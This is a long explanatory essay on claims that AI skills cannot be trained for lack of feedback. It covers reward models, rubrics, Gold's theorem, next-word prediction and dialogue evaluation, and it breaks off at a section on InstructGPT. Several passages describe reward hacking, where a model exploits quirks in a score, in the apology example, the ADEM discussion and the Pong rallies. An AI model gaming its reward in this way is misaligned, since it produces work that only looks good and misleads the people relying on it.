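# Claims that an AI skill cannot be trained for lack of feedback, and what became of them

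## What the argument says and how to score it

Machine-learning systems acquire skills through training. A program measures how well the system did at a task, adjusts the system's internal numbers so that it would have done slightly better, and repeats the process many times. Because training depends on this measurement, people have argued since at least the 1960s that AI cannot be trained in a skill if nothing can score its attempts. This lack-of-feedback argument has been applied to learning a language, open-ended conversation and proving theorems. People on an internet forum also applied it to persuasion, on the ground that nobody can measure at scale how persuasive a reply was. The argument matters for forecasting because anyone who accepts it can rule out AI soon acquiring a skill, including a dangerous one.

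### The premises

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A skill improves only when training optimises the system against a score for that skill.
2. For the skill in question, no usable score exists.
3. So nobody can train a system to have the skill.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so any dispute has to be about whether they are true. The first is stronger than it looks, because it rules out acquiring the skill as a by-product of training on something else or by copying people who have it. The second rules out automatic checks, human ratings, and any stand-in built from human ratings. Whether it holds depends mostly on the word "usable". A score is usable if it is practical to apply to a very large number of attempts and the attempts it ranks higher really are better. That can change from one year to the next, so it matters whether a claimant means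 that no usable score exists today or that none ever could. Refuting a premise removes this reason for thinking the skill can't be trained, but it doesn't prove that the skill can be.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, makes the best recent case for taking the premises seriously. Wei's "law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable to the extent that everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a machine can check many at once, and the check tracks real quality with little noise and ranks solutions by how good they are. Wei's reasoning is mostly about speed, since a network learns most when it can take many corrective steps and each step carries a lot of information. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), similarly requires that attempts can be restarted,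 run in large numbers and rewarded automatically.

Wei's law is weaker than the lack-of-feedback argument, though it is easy to use it as one. "Proportional" implies that a task that is hard to check is hard to train AI to do, but not impossible. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, but that prediction doesn't cover tasks that are hard to verify. Wei points out that most benchmarks (the standard tests on which researchers compare models) are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them, but grants that a benchmark without most of the properties that make a task easy to verify would have struggled to become popular. The evidence therefore includes very few of the tasks that the lack-of-feedback argument is about.

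Much of the argument's appeal probably comes from how humans learn. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) reproduces a list from research on expertise that links good expert performance to available feedback and poor performance to its absence. The paper adds that performance drops steeply when feedback is missing or delayed. The pattern is real, but the analogy with AI is loose because a language model, unlike a trainee doctor, starts from the written record of enormous numbers of people, many of whom did get feedback.

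### Four things "no feedback" can mean

Sometimes no information about quality exists. An employer that hires only applicants above a test cut-off never finds out how well those it rejected would have done the job. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) uses this case to illustrate a "wicked" environment, one in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. The employer would have to create the information by hiring some low scorers, because more records of the people it hired would not supply it.

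In other cases, people can judge the result but nobody can write down the rule. People can tell good scrambled eggs from bad, but a programmer who wants a robot to learn to make them has to express "good" as a function of the robot's sensors, and it is unclear how to start. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks like this, where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't specify it and perhaps can't demonstrate it.

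Or judging may take too much work. Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. An editor will accept that for one essay, but training may need verdicts on many thousands. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) includes this difficulty among its five research problems as "scalable supervision", where the objective is clear enough but "too expensive to evaluate frequently".

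Finally, the result may come late, or chance may obscure it. Wei's example is a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Any one person who tries it may fall ill or thrive for unrelated reasons. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein concluded that the likely quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. A single dieter has an unpredictable environment and little chance to learn from it. Chance alone is easier to overcome than delay, because purely random errors tend to cancel out over enough cases. Hogarth and colleagues class a noisy environment as "kind" if the noise is random, although they acknowledge that a lot of noise can leave a learner worse off than some "wicked" environments would.

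Only a complete absence of information supports the second premise as stated. In the other situations the information exists but is in the wrong form, costs too much or comes at the wrong time, and engineers can sometimes do something about these problems. Wei gives two examples of work done in advance that makes checking easy: an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a programming problem. Whether a usable score exists therefore depends partly on how much effort people have put into making one, so showing that feedback is expensive is not enough to show that training is impossible.

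### How a model learns to apologise

Suppose a company wants its language model to write good apologies to customers. Nobody has a formula for a good apology, so the argument seems to apply to this task.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The collection includes many apologies, in letters, novels and corporate statements, often with the recipient's reply, and a model that predicts such text well has learned a good deal about how apologies go. The score at this stage is the prediction error, which measures how well the model guesses text. Nobody has graded the apologies. The essayist Gwern argues that internet-scale text poses so many difficult problems that OpenAI's GPT models learned how to pick up new tasks, although nobody had designed them to. After pretraining, the model can produce a typical apology, and just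 as readily a bad one, because the collection was full of bad ones too.

Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report, reports that improvements in AI increasingly come from this stage. The simplest form of post-training is imitation. Staff write some good apologies, and the model learns to produce similar text. This requires people who can do the task but no way to score it, and the model is unlikely to do better than its teachers. Wei, in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, recommends using imitation until the model sometimes succeeds, then letting it learn from its own attempts.

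A model learns from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the cycle for questions with checkable answers: the model generates several answers to each question, training adjusts it towards the correct ones, and the process repeats with the same questions. For the apology, the model might write eight letters about one late delivery. Each letter gets a score, and training makes letters like the high-scoring ones more likely. The lack-of-feedback argument is about what could provide that score.

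The cleanest option is a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check. One of Lambert's examples is the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the model's final answer and awards 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's function on inputs with known outputs. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now train all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, and the advances have been greatest where answers are easy to verify. Such a program can check very little about an apology. It can count words and look for "sorry", but a model trained on that check will learn to write letters that pass it, whether or not they are good apologies.

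The company could instead build a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate a letter. Christiano and colleagues worked out a version of this for simulated robots and video games, and their method carries over to text. People see two attempts and pick the better one. The reward model gives each attempt a number r, and training fits those numbers so that they predict people's choices through this formula:

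P(people prefer A to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

If two letters have equal numbers, the model predicts that people will prefer each half the time. If the numbers differ by 1, it predicts that people will prefer the higher letter about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Once the reward model fits well enough, it can score letters that no person has read, which reduces the amount of human judging needed. In the 2017 experiments, people compared clips one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per pair, and gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand. The method thus provided feedback both where nobody could write a rule for the reward and where having people judge every attempt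 was impractical.

Feedback can also come from a rubric, a written checklist that a person or another model uses to grade the letter. Something close to a rubric for apologies already exists. Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016), in *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, presented people with apologies containing one or more of six components and found that those with more components worked better. The Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements* lists them: regret, an explanation of what went wrong, acknowledgement of responsibility, repentance, an offer of repair and a request for forgiveness. Acknowledging responsibility mattered most, so a sensible rubric would give it extra weight. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, covers their use alongside verifiable rewards and on tasks that have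 none. A second survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), cites consistent gains from rubrics on medical and scientific questions, compared with having a model grade each answer as a whole.

The rubric and the reward model are both proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the company wants, which is for the customer to trust it again. That trust returns weeks later, if at all, and depends on much besides the letter. Lewicki and colleagues found that apologies worked better after failures of competence than after failures of integrity, so a letter with all six components may help in one dispute and do little in another. Optimising a reward model too hard usually leads to reward hacking, according to Yang's lecture notes in *RL from Verifiable Rewards*, in which the model being trained exploits quirks in the score and stops getting better at the task. *Aligning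 Autoresearch* (2026) describes long-windedness as a standard symptom and adds that ratings from non-experts cannot certify expert quality. Even the human ratings that a proxy imitates can be inconsistent. For stories, *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) treats human evaluation as the gold standard but describes it as slow, expensive and low in agreement between raters.

Yang holds that verifiable rewards eliminate the proxy problem. That seems right only when passing the check is the same as meeting the goal, as with the sum of the primes. The check for "sorry" is perfectly reliable but nearly worthless as a measure of the goal. Hogarth and colleagues retell a medical story in which the feedback looked even better but was misleading. A New York physician in the early 20th century became known for spotting typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. The physician was always right because the physician's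 own hands were spreading the disease.

The remaining way to get a better apology is transfer, in which training on some tasks improves performance on a task that nobody trained. A model that has become better at working out what went wrong in a chain of events, or at following detailed instructions, may write better apologies without ever being rewarded for one. Lambert reports that gains from training on checkable questions carry over to new questions and to some, though not necessarily all, domains that the models have never seen. Lambert also prints two poems about a goldfish by models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The ordinary model writes its poem immediately, while the reasoning model, which was trained heavily on checkable problems, first makes notes on imagery, movement and rhyme. The planning clearly extends to poetry, though readers can judge for themselves whether the second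 poem is better.

### Scoring a claim

To judge a past claim fairly, we need to know who made it, when, exactly how strong it was, and what result would refute it. Armstrong and colleagues offer good rules for working this out. They look for the most reasonable falsifiable version of a prediction, without exaggerating or weakening it to suit their own views. They also go by what the author wrote at the time and ignore later clarifications, because people misremember their own forecasts as better than they were. The strength of a claim matters most, because claims that sound alike can be refuted by very different results.

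| Wording | What refutes it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| "AI cannot learn this" | A system with the skill, however it got there | A system that passes a much easier test |
| "This method will not produce it" | A system that got the skill by this method | Success by another method |
| "We have no metric for it yet" | A usable metric that existed at the time | A metric that someone invented afterwards |

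Each claim then gets one of four verdicts. It has failed if someone has produced the result that refutes it as written. It has failed in part if the result covers only some of the cases, such as short conversations when the claim was about conversation in general. It is still standing if nobody has produced the result, which doesn't show that the claim is true, since perhaps hardly anyone has tried. It was "never claimed in that form" if later writers credit an author with a "cannot" that the original does not contain.

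That last verdict is common because many statements now cited as "cannot" claims were narrower in print. Armstrong and colleagues give an example from a neighbouring debate, Bruce Edmonds's argument that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance. This is compatible with a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, though it can seem to rule out AI altogether. In a current example, Kyars writes in *What is RLVR?* that "the more verifiable a task, the more we can improve it" and calls writing "extremely unverifiable". This is a claim about relative ease, though a hostile reader could turn it into a claim that models cannot learn to write. A hard-to-check skill that improved as readily as the checkable ones would count against it.

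A single word can change the meaning of a claim. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "using human feedback directly as a reward function is prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Omitting "directly" would turn this into a claim that training such systems on human judgement is prohibitively expensive, which the rest of their paper contradicts by describing how they did it.

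## Learning a language from examples alone, 1967 to 2026

The oldest mathematical version of the lack-of-feedback argument grew out of a puzzle about how children learn to speak. Adults talk to children all day but rarely tell them which sentences are ungrammatical. *'Ideal learning' of natural language* (Chater and Vitányi) cites research from 1970 suggesting that children also make little use of the few corrections they get. Linguists call information about which sentences are wrong "negative evidence". Without it, a child whose grammar is too permissive seems to have no way of finding out. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives the example of a child learning English who also accepts "Kicked Mary the boy". Every correct English sentence fits this child's grammar, so no sentence the child hears will contradict it. Yet children don't grow up accepting such sentences.

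### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold formalized the problem in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). He defined a language as a set of strings. The learner has a class of candidate languages, one of which is the target, and receives strings from the target one at a time. The strings can come in any order, with repeats, as long as every string in the target eventually appears. After each string, the learner names a candidate. It identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, it always names the right language, even if it can't detect that it has reached that point. A class is identifiable if one learner can do this for every language in it, whatever the order of the strings.

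Suppose the language to be learned is either the infinite set of all strings of a's (a, aa, aaa and so on) or some finite set of those strings, such as {a, aa}. A learner could always guess exactly the set of strings it has seen so far. If the language is finite, the learner will eventually have seen all of it and will be right from then on. If the language is infinite, the learner will always be wrong, because at any moment it has seen only finitely many strings. A learner that guesses the infinite language instead will never see a string that contradicts its guess, even if the language is actually {a, aa}.

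No cleverer learner can succeed on every candidate either, because an adversary can choose examples that defeat it. The adversary first shows "a" over and over. This is a valid presentation of {a}, so the learner must eventually guess {a}. The adversary then switches to repeating "aa". The examples so far fit {a, aa}, so the learner must eventually guess that, and the adversary switches to "aaa", and so on. If the learner ever fails to make the expected guess, the adversary keeps repeating the current string, and the learner has failed on a finite language. If it makes every expected guess, it changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on an answer. The sequence then contains every string of a's, so the learner has failed on the infinite language.

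Negative evidence removes the difficulty. If someone goes through all the strings of a's and labels each one "in" or "out", the learner can eventually identify any of the candidate languages. It guesses the infinite language until it meets a string labelled "out", and from then on guesses the set of strings labelled "in" so far.

The same problem affects far richer classes of languages. As Johnson explains, it arises whenever a class includes an endless chain of languages, each containing the one before, plus the language that combines them all. Gold showed that even the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, cannot be identified from correct examples alone. Much larger classes can be identified when the examples are labelled as correct or incorrect.

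### From the theorem to innate grammar

Many cognitive scientists treated the theorem as evidence about the human mind. Johnson reconstructs their reasoning as follows. Children learn their language without negative evidence. Gold's theorem would make this impossible if a child could entertain any language at all, so something must restrict the grammars that a child considers. Since the restriction is complicated and the child needs it early, the child is unlikely to have learned it, so it must be innate.

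According to this argument, inborn knowledge of grammar makes up for the feedback that children lack. If the argument is sound, a program that has no such knowledge and only reads correct sentences should fail to learn a language.

Johnson argues that much of the debate rested on misreadings, many of them by people who wanted to resist the conclusion. Terrence Deacon attributed the difficulty to the layered structure of sentences, but Gold's proof doesn't depend on that structure and applies even to strings of a's, which have almost none. Jeffrey Elman and colleagues wrote that relative clauses may make a language unlearnable, but in Gold's sense no single language can be unlearnable, because a learner that always guesses that language will be right. Fiona Cowie objected that children don't test every logically possible grammar and that general preferences, such as favouring more general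 hypotheses, would be enough. But the theorem covers every possible learner, including those with preferences.

Jesse Prinz's 2002 proposal is the most interesting of these in hindsight. Prinz suggested that children predict what adults will say next and treat a failed prediction as evidence against the rule behind it, which would give them plenty of negative evidence without anyone correcting them. Johnson replies that the theorem covers any learner, including one who does this. Johnson is right about that, but Prinz described a way to get useful feedback from ordinary text that is very close to what later worked.

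Johnson's own objection is that the argument for innate grammar uses "learnable" in two senses. Gold's learner must get the language exactly right for every order of presentation, but may take as long as it needs. A child needs to end up with something close enough to the language, in a normal home, by about the age of five. Johnson calls Gold's notion "identifiable" and the child's "acquirable", and shows that neither implies the other. Natural languages are clearly acquirable, but Gold's theorem doesn't show that acquiring them takes either negative evidence or built-in restrictions. The theorem does apply to identifiability, but nobody has shown that natural languages are identifiable. Johnson compares the situation to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetical truth but has not hindered people who make calculators.

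### A learner that reads typical text

Chater and Vitányi proved that a learner can succeed if no adversary arranges the text. They assume that the text comes from some computable process with an element of chance. This weak assumption covers every kind of grammar that linguists currently use. Their learner considers all the computer programs that could have produced the text so far. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so short programs count for much more than long ones. It then predicts what comes next by combining the programs' weighted predictions.

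To state the result, write the text as a string of 0s and 1s. At each digit, compare the probability that the learner gives to a 0 with the true probability, and square the difference. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the true process. A theorem that Ray Solomonoff published in 1978 then gives:

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35 × K

The total error is finite even for an infinitely long text, so the average error must shrink towards zero. If the shortest program were a billion bits long, the total error could not exceed about 350 million, or an average of 0.00035 per digit over a trillion digits.

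Chater and Vitányi derive a similar limit for overgeneralisation, the mistake that had seemed impossible to correct. The probabilities that the learner gives to ungrammatical next words have a finite sum, even over an endless text. This is possible because the learner can treat absence as evidence. Someone who has heard "went" thousands of times and never "goed" can reasonably conclude that "goed" is not a word, since it would have come up by now.

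The same reasoning applies to the strings of a's. If speakers of the infinite language say "a" half the time, "aa" a quarter of the time, and so on, the chance of hearing "a" a thousand times in a row is one in 2^1000. A sensible learner who hears this will conclude that the language is probably just {a}. Gold's adversary can make that conclusion wrong by holding back "aa" for the first billion strings, but parents don't do this.

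Chater and Vitányi showed that correct examples contain enough information to learn from, but they also stated the result's limits. No computer can carry out their learner's calculation exactly, because it runs over all possible programs. The theorem also allows the learner unlimited text, and it does not show whether a child's brain works this way. Chater and Vitányi left open whether a real machine could extract the information.

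### "No such direct measure of success"

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman distinguish two kinds of problem in the chapter *Unsupervised Learning* of their standard statistics textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. In supervised learning, each example comes with a correct answer, so a program can measure how far off its own answer was. In unsupervised learning, there are only the examples, and the aim is to find structure in them. For this second kind, they write, "there is no such direct measure of success", which can sound like the lack-of-feedback argument applied to all learning from raw data.

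In context, this remark is about checking results. In one of the chapter's examples, a program searches 6,876 questionnaires from shopping-mall customers for answers that tend to occur together. It finds 6,288 rules. One is that people who live alone without children usually speak English at home. There is no answer key to show which rules are worth having, and the textbook says that "effectiveness is a matter of opinion" for such methods. The passage does not imply that a program cannot learn from unlabelled data.

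A few pages later, the same chapter describes a way to create the missing answers. A programmer mixes the real data with an equal weight of artificial data from a known source, labels the real points 1 and the artificial points 0, and trains a program to tell them apart. If the program gives a point an 80% chance of being real, then real data are four times as common there as artificial data. Since the distribution of the artificial data is known, this ratio gives an estimate of the distribution of the real data. The method turns an unsupervised problem into a supervised one, where the program's answers can be scored, without anyone labelling data by hand.

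Stanford teaching slides titled *Unsupervised Learning* say that prediction is not the goal of the field because there is no "response variable", meaning no answer to predict. But text does provide answers, since each word can be predicted from the words before it.

### Next-word prediction as a score

The usual score for next-word prediction is the log loss. A model reads a text of N words and, before each one, gives a probability to every word that might come next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that it gave to the words that actually came:

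loss = −(1/N) × [ln p(word 1) + ln p(word 2, given word 1) + … + ln p(word N, given all earlier words)]

A model that gave every actual word a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. The less likely the model thought the actual word was, the more that word adds. (In practice the units are often fragments of words, called tokens.)

Suppose a model is predicting the word after "The keys to the cabinet", and the only candidates are "is" and "are". The nearest noun is singular, and the model gives "is" a probability of 0.7 and "are" 0.3. The next word in the text is "are", so the loss on this word is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. Training adjusts the model so that next time it gives "are", say, 0.6, for a loss of about 0.51. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, "is" falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The model has become less likely to write "The keys to the cabinet is", even though nobody labelled it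 as wrong. Across many such sentences, the simplest way to predict the verb accurately is to track which noun is the subject.

The log loss also discourages overconfidence. If "are" follows in 95% of such sentences and careless writers use "is" in the rest, a model that gives "are" a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of about 0.20. A model that gives it 0.999 has a higher average loss, about 0.35, because its loss is so large when "is" appears. Expected loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies. The amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds this minimum is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and Chater and Vitányi's proofs put a limit on it.

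How well a model predicts the next word is an objective metric, since a fixed rule computes it from any text without anyone's judgement. People wanted models that could use language, not just predict it, but a model that predicts well can also write by repeatedly picking a next word according to its own probabilities and adding it to the text. Chater and Vitányi prove that, given enough text, their ideal learner's contributions to a conversation become statistically indistinguishable from those of other speakers. They also point out that prediction is a very demanding test, since what someone will say next depends on meaning, the situation and facts about the world as well as grammar.

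Learning from prediction was not new when it started to work. Chater and Vitányi trace the use of prediction as a measure to Claude Shannon in 1951, and neural networks were learning from it by 1990. Those networks were small, and Johnson mentions that Elman had difficulty training one to process even simplified sentences with relative clauses. The networks that later succeeded differed mostly in scale.

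In 2019 the AI company OpenAI released GPT-2 with a paper titled *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The network had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and had learned to predict the text of about eight million web pages. It could continue a story for several paragraphs in mostly grammatical English, although it tended to repeat itself, change the subject abruptly and write about things like fires burning under water. GPT-3, released in 2020, was over a hundred times larger and also learned by predicting text, this time from about 300 billion tokens. In OpenAI's tests, people trying to tell its short news articles from those by human journalists were right about 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Developers later added human ratings to the training of such models to make them more useful in conversation, but the models already wrote fluently by then.

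### Generating without identifying

GPT-3 showed that the skill could be learned in practice, but not how this fits with Gold's theorem, which is still true. Chater and Vitányi's answer is that real text is typical text and that approximate learning is good enough. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a more surprising answer, because it keeps Gold's assumption that an adversary chooses the examples.

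Kleinberg and Mullainathan change only the task. As before, an adversary reveals the strings of an unknown language one by one, in any order. The learner now has to produce a string from the language that the adversary hasn't shown yet, rather than name the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is correct. Nobody tells it whether its attempts are right. All the candidate languages must be infinite, since otherwise the learner could run out of new strings, so the example with finite sets of a's doesn't carry over. They prove that one algorithm can succeed for any list of such languages, including lists for which Gold's theorem rules out identification.

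They illustrate the difference with sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers. Some candidate sequences have a starting point, such as 4, 7, 10, 13 and so on, and others extend forever in both directions. A learner that has to name the sequence can fall into Gold's trap. Each time it settles on an answer such as "all whole numbers from −5 upwards", the adversary can show it the next number down, in this case −6. If this goes on forever, the right answer was "all whole numbers". A learner that only has to continue the sequence avoids this problem. Once it has seen 4 and 10, it can answer 16, 22 and 28, which are certain to belong wherever the sequence starts and whether the true spacing is 6, 3, 2 or 1.

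The general proof has to work for lists without such a pattern. A learner that generates from the first language on the list that fits all the strings so far will fail if a larger language that contains the true one comes before it, because correct examples will never rule the larger language out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore have the learner look for "critical" languages, which fit the strings so far and lie entirely inside every earlier language on the list that also fits.

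The examples eventually rule out every language earlier in the list that doesn't contain the whole true language. From then on, every earlier language that still fits the examples contains the true one, which makes the true language permanently critical. Each critical language is contained in the critical languages before it. At each step the learner looks a little further down the list and generates from the last critical language it can find. Once the search has passed the true language, that last one is either the true language or a subset of it, so everything the learner generates is correct, even though it never finds out which language is the true one.

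The learner may lose breadth, producing correct strings from a narrower and narrower part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to "mode collapse", in which a generative model produces acceptable but monotonous output, and they compare the learner's early mistakes to the false statements that language models generate. They don't suggest that GPT-3 runs their algorithm, and real models clearly do exploit the statistics of text. For an infinite list, the theorem also gives no advance limit on how many examples the learner will need. But it does prove that a learner can come to produce a language correctly without ever being told whether an attempt was right, even under the conditions that made Gold's problem impossible.

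### How much text a child gets

The best remaining defence of the innateness argument is that GPT-3 was trained on far more language than a child hears. Johnson cites an estimate that a child acquires a language after hearing about 4.3 million sentences. Even at a generous ten words per sentence, GPT-3's training text was some five thousand times as long. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what a learner without built-in grammar could do with only as much language as a child hears.

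*Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir, 2024) reports a test of whether neural networks can learn grammar from text alone. The researchers chose constructions that are rare in everyday speech but on which adults have firm intuitions, such as the "parasitic gap". English speakers accept "Which report did you file without reading?", in which both "file" and "reading" lack an object, but reject "Which report did you file the letter without reading?" A network that has learned the pattern should assign the acceptable version a higher probability. Networks trained on roughly as much text as a child hears did not reliably do so. One network improved considerably when the researchers added examples of the rare constructions to its training text, probably because ordinary text of that size contains too few of them.

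Lan and colleagues take this as support for innate knowledge, since children end up with the right intuitions from similar input. The step from networks to children is open to question, because a pattern that a few kinds of network missed might still be learnable. Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner shows how much better a learner could be in principle. Children also hear language in situations that help them work out what it means, whereas the networks had only text. Still, the finding is evidence against the view that GPT-3 settled the question for children.

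The psychologist Steven Piantadosi comes close to that view in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023). Piantadosi argues that language models acquired sophisticated syntax from prediction alone, with no grammar built in, and that this disproves the claim that such learning is impossible in principle. Piantadosi seems right about that, but Lan and colleagues' claim is about learning from a fixed amount of text, and evidence from a model trained on the web can't refute it.

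The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to training on 100 million words or fewer, about what a child might hear by early adolescence. Its organisers reported that the best entries in the first year scored higher on the competition's tests, many of which cover grammar, than models trained on trillions of words. Those entries learned by filling in hidden words, a task similar to next-word prediction. In 2025 the organisers added a track in which a small model can also learn by interacting with a teacher, which is making it possible to measure whether feedback helps a model learn more efficiently from a child-sized amount of language.

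### Verdicts

Gold's theorem is about identifying a language exactly from every possible presentation, and Chater and Vitányi note that Gold thought this last requirement might be too strong. He never made the unqualified claim that a machine cannot learn a language from text. The textbook remark by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman was not such a claim either, because it was about how to judge results.

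The stronger claim, that no learner without built-in grammar could acquire a natural language from correct examples alone, has failed. GPT-3 is the counterexample, although its training text did contain some negative evidence. The web includes grammar guides and language-learning forums that print wrong sentences and mark them as wrong. Such evidence was a tiny share of the text, and a model would already need a good deal of English to use it.

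The claim that a learner could not acquire a language from examples alone, given only as much text as a child encounters, has failed in part. Small models now pass many tests of grammar, but Lan and colleagues studied constructions, including parasitic gaps, that remain a problem for the networks they tested. A network that mastered parasitic gaps from a child-sized collection of text, with no extra examples of them added, would remove the best evidence for the rest of the claim.

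## Open-ended dialogue, 2016 to 2025

Predicting text teaches a model to write fluently, but a fluent reply can still be bad. Conversation is hard to score because most remarks have many good replies, while a transcript contains only one reply to each. Around 2016, researchers were training chatbots on large collections of recorded conversations and had no dependable automatic way to judge a new reply.

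### Scoring replies against a transcript

Dialogue researchers mostly borrowed metrics from machine translation and summarisation. BLEU, the best known, counts the words and short runs of words that a machine's output shares with a human-written reference. This makes some sense for translation, since two good translations of a sentence tend to overlap. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) illustrates why it makes less sense for conversation. Someone suggests going to see a movie, and in the transcript the friend refuses and asks to do something active. A chatbot that agrees and mentions a film about Turing has also replied well, but its BLEU score is 0 because the two replies share no words.

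To find out how much this mattered, Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from technical chat about the Ubuntu operating system. For each conversation, they collected one reply from a person, three from chatbots and one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how reasonable each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed only slightly with the others' and compared the remaining ratings with the automatic scores. In the table, 1 means a score ranks the replies exactly as people do, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

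| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, counting single words and pairs | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| METEOR, which also accepts synonyms | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE, based on the longest shared sequence of words | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of average word meaning | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the Ubuntu correlations for automatic metrics was distinguishable from zero. The last row slightly overstates how consistent people are, because the average of about a dozen ratings is steadier than any one person's. The volunteers still clearly shared a sense of what a good reply was, but the researchers had no rule that captured it.

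Someone who used these metrics without checking them against people's judgments could easily have missed the problem, because the ones based on word meaning separated some chatbots from others with small margins of error, which looks like evidence that they measure quality. Those same metrics gave a high score to a reply that told a sad person "i'm just so happy for you", probably in part because "happy" is close in meaning to "welcome", which appeared in the real reply.

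Liu and colleagues suggested training an evaluator on human ratings like the ones they had collected. If that turned out to be as hard as dialogue itself, they wrote, "we must concede and always use human evaluations", with rough metrics alongside. They did not claim in this paper that chatbots couldn't learn to converse for lack of a metric.

Members of the same group tried two ways around the problem. Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016), in *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, had the program choose a reply instead of writing one. The program sees a conversation and five candidate replies, one of them real, so a computer can mark its answer automatically, and guessing scores 20%. On the Ubuntu conversations, a neural network chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 53% for paid online participants who knew little about Ubuntu and 84% for computer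 science students who knew it well. The test gave a usable score with room for improvement, but it measured a different skill, because a program can recognise the real reply among four random ones without being able to write a good one.

The other way to get feedback was to train a model to rate replies. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), Lowe and others presented ADEM, a network that predicts how a person would rate a reply. Its predictions correlated significantly with human ratings but stayed too close to the average, probably because its training penalised large errors so heavily that a middling guess was safest. In *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019), Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues tried to fool the network and found that even reversing a text's word order could confuse it. A chatbot trained to maximise such a score might have learned to exploit these errors.

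### Learning from comparisons

The approach that worked also used a learned evaluator, but one that learned from people's comparisons of outputs, like the reward model for apologies. The policy, the model that produces the outputs, is then trained to score well with the evaluator. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people compared outputs much more consistently than they assigned absolute scores.

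Dividing the earlier formula for apologies through by exp r(A) gives a shorter version, in which r is again the reward model's score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose reply A has a score of 2 and reply B a score of 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. If the person chooses A, the reward model's loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training moves the scores closer together. Scores of 1.7 and 1.3, for example, would reduce the predicted chance for A to 0.60. Since a network computes the scores from the text, the adjustment also changes the scores of similar replies that nobody has compared. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

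Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons, and it could then land upright and flip again. The researchers also tried the method on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the system and used to check its performance. On eight standard robotics tasks, the system did nearly as well with about 700 comparisons as when it trained on the real score. Video games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips from that game are confusing to judge.

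When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, an early sign of later trouble. A system playing Pong, for example, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The researchers fixed this by continuing to collect comparisons as the system's behaviour changed.

### From summaries to InstructGPT

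The backflip didn't show that the method would work for language. Anyone can see whether a robot has landed on its feet, but judging a piece of writing takes longer, and people disagree about it.

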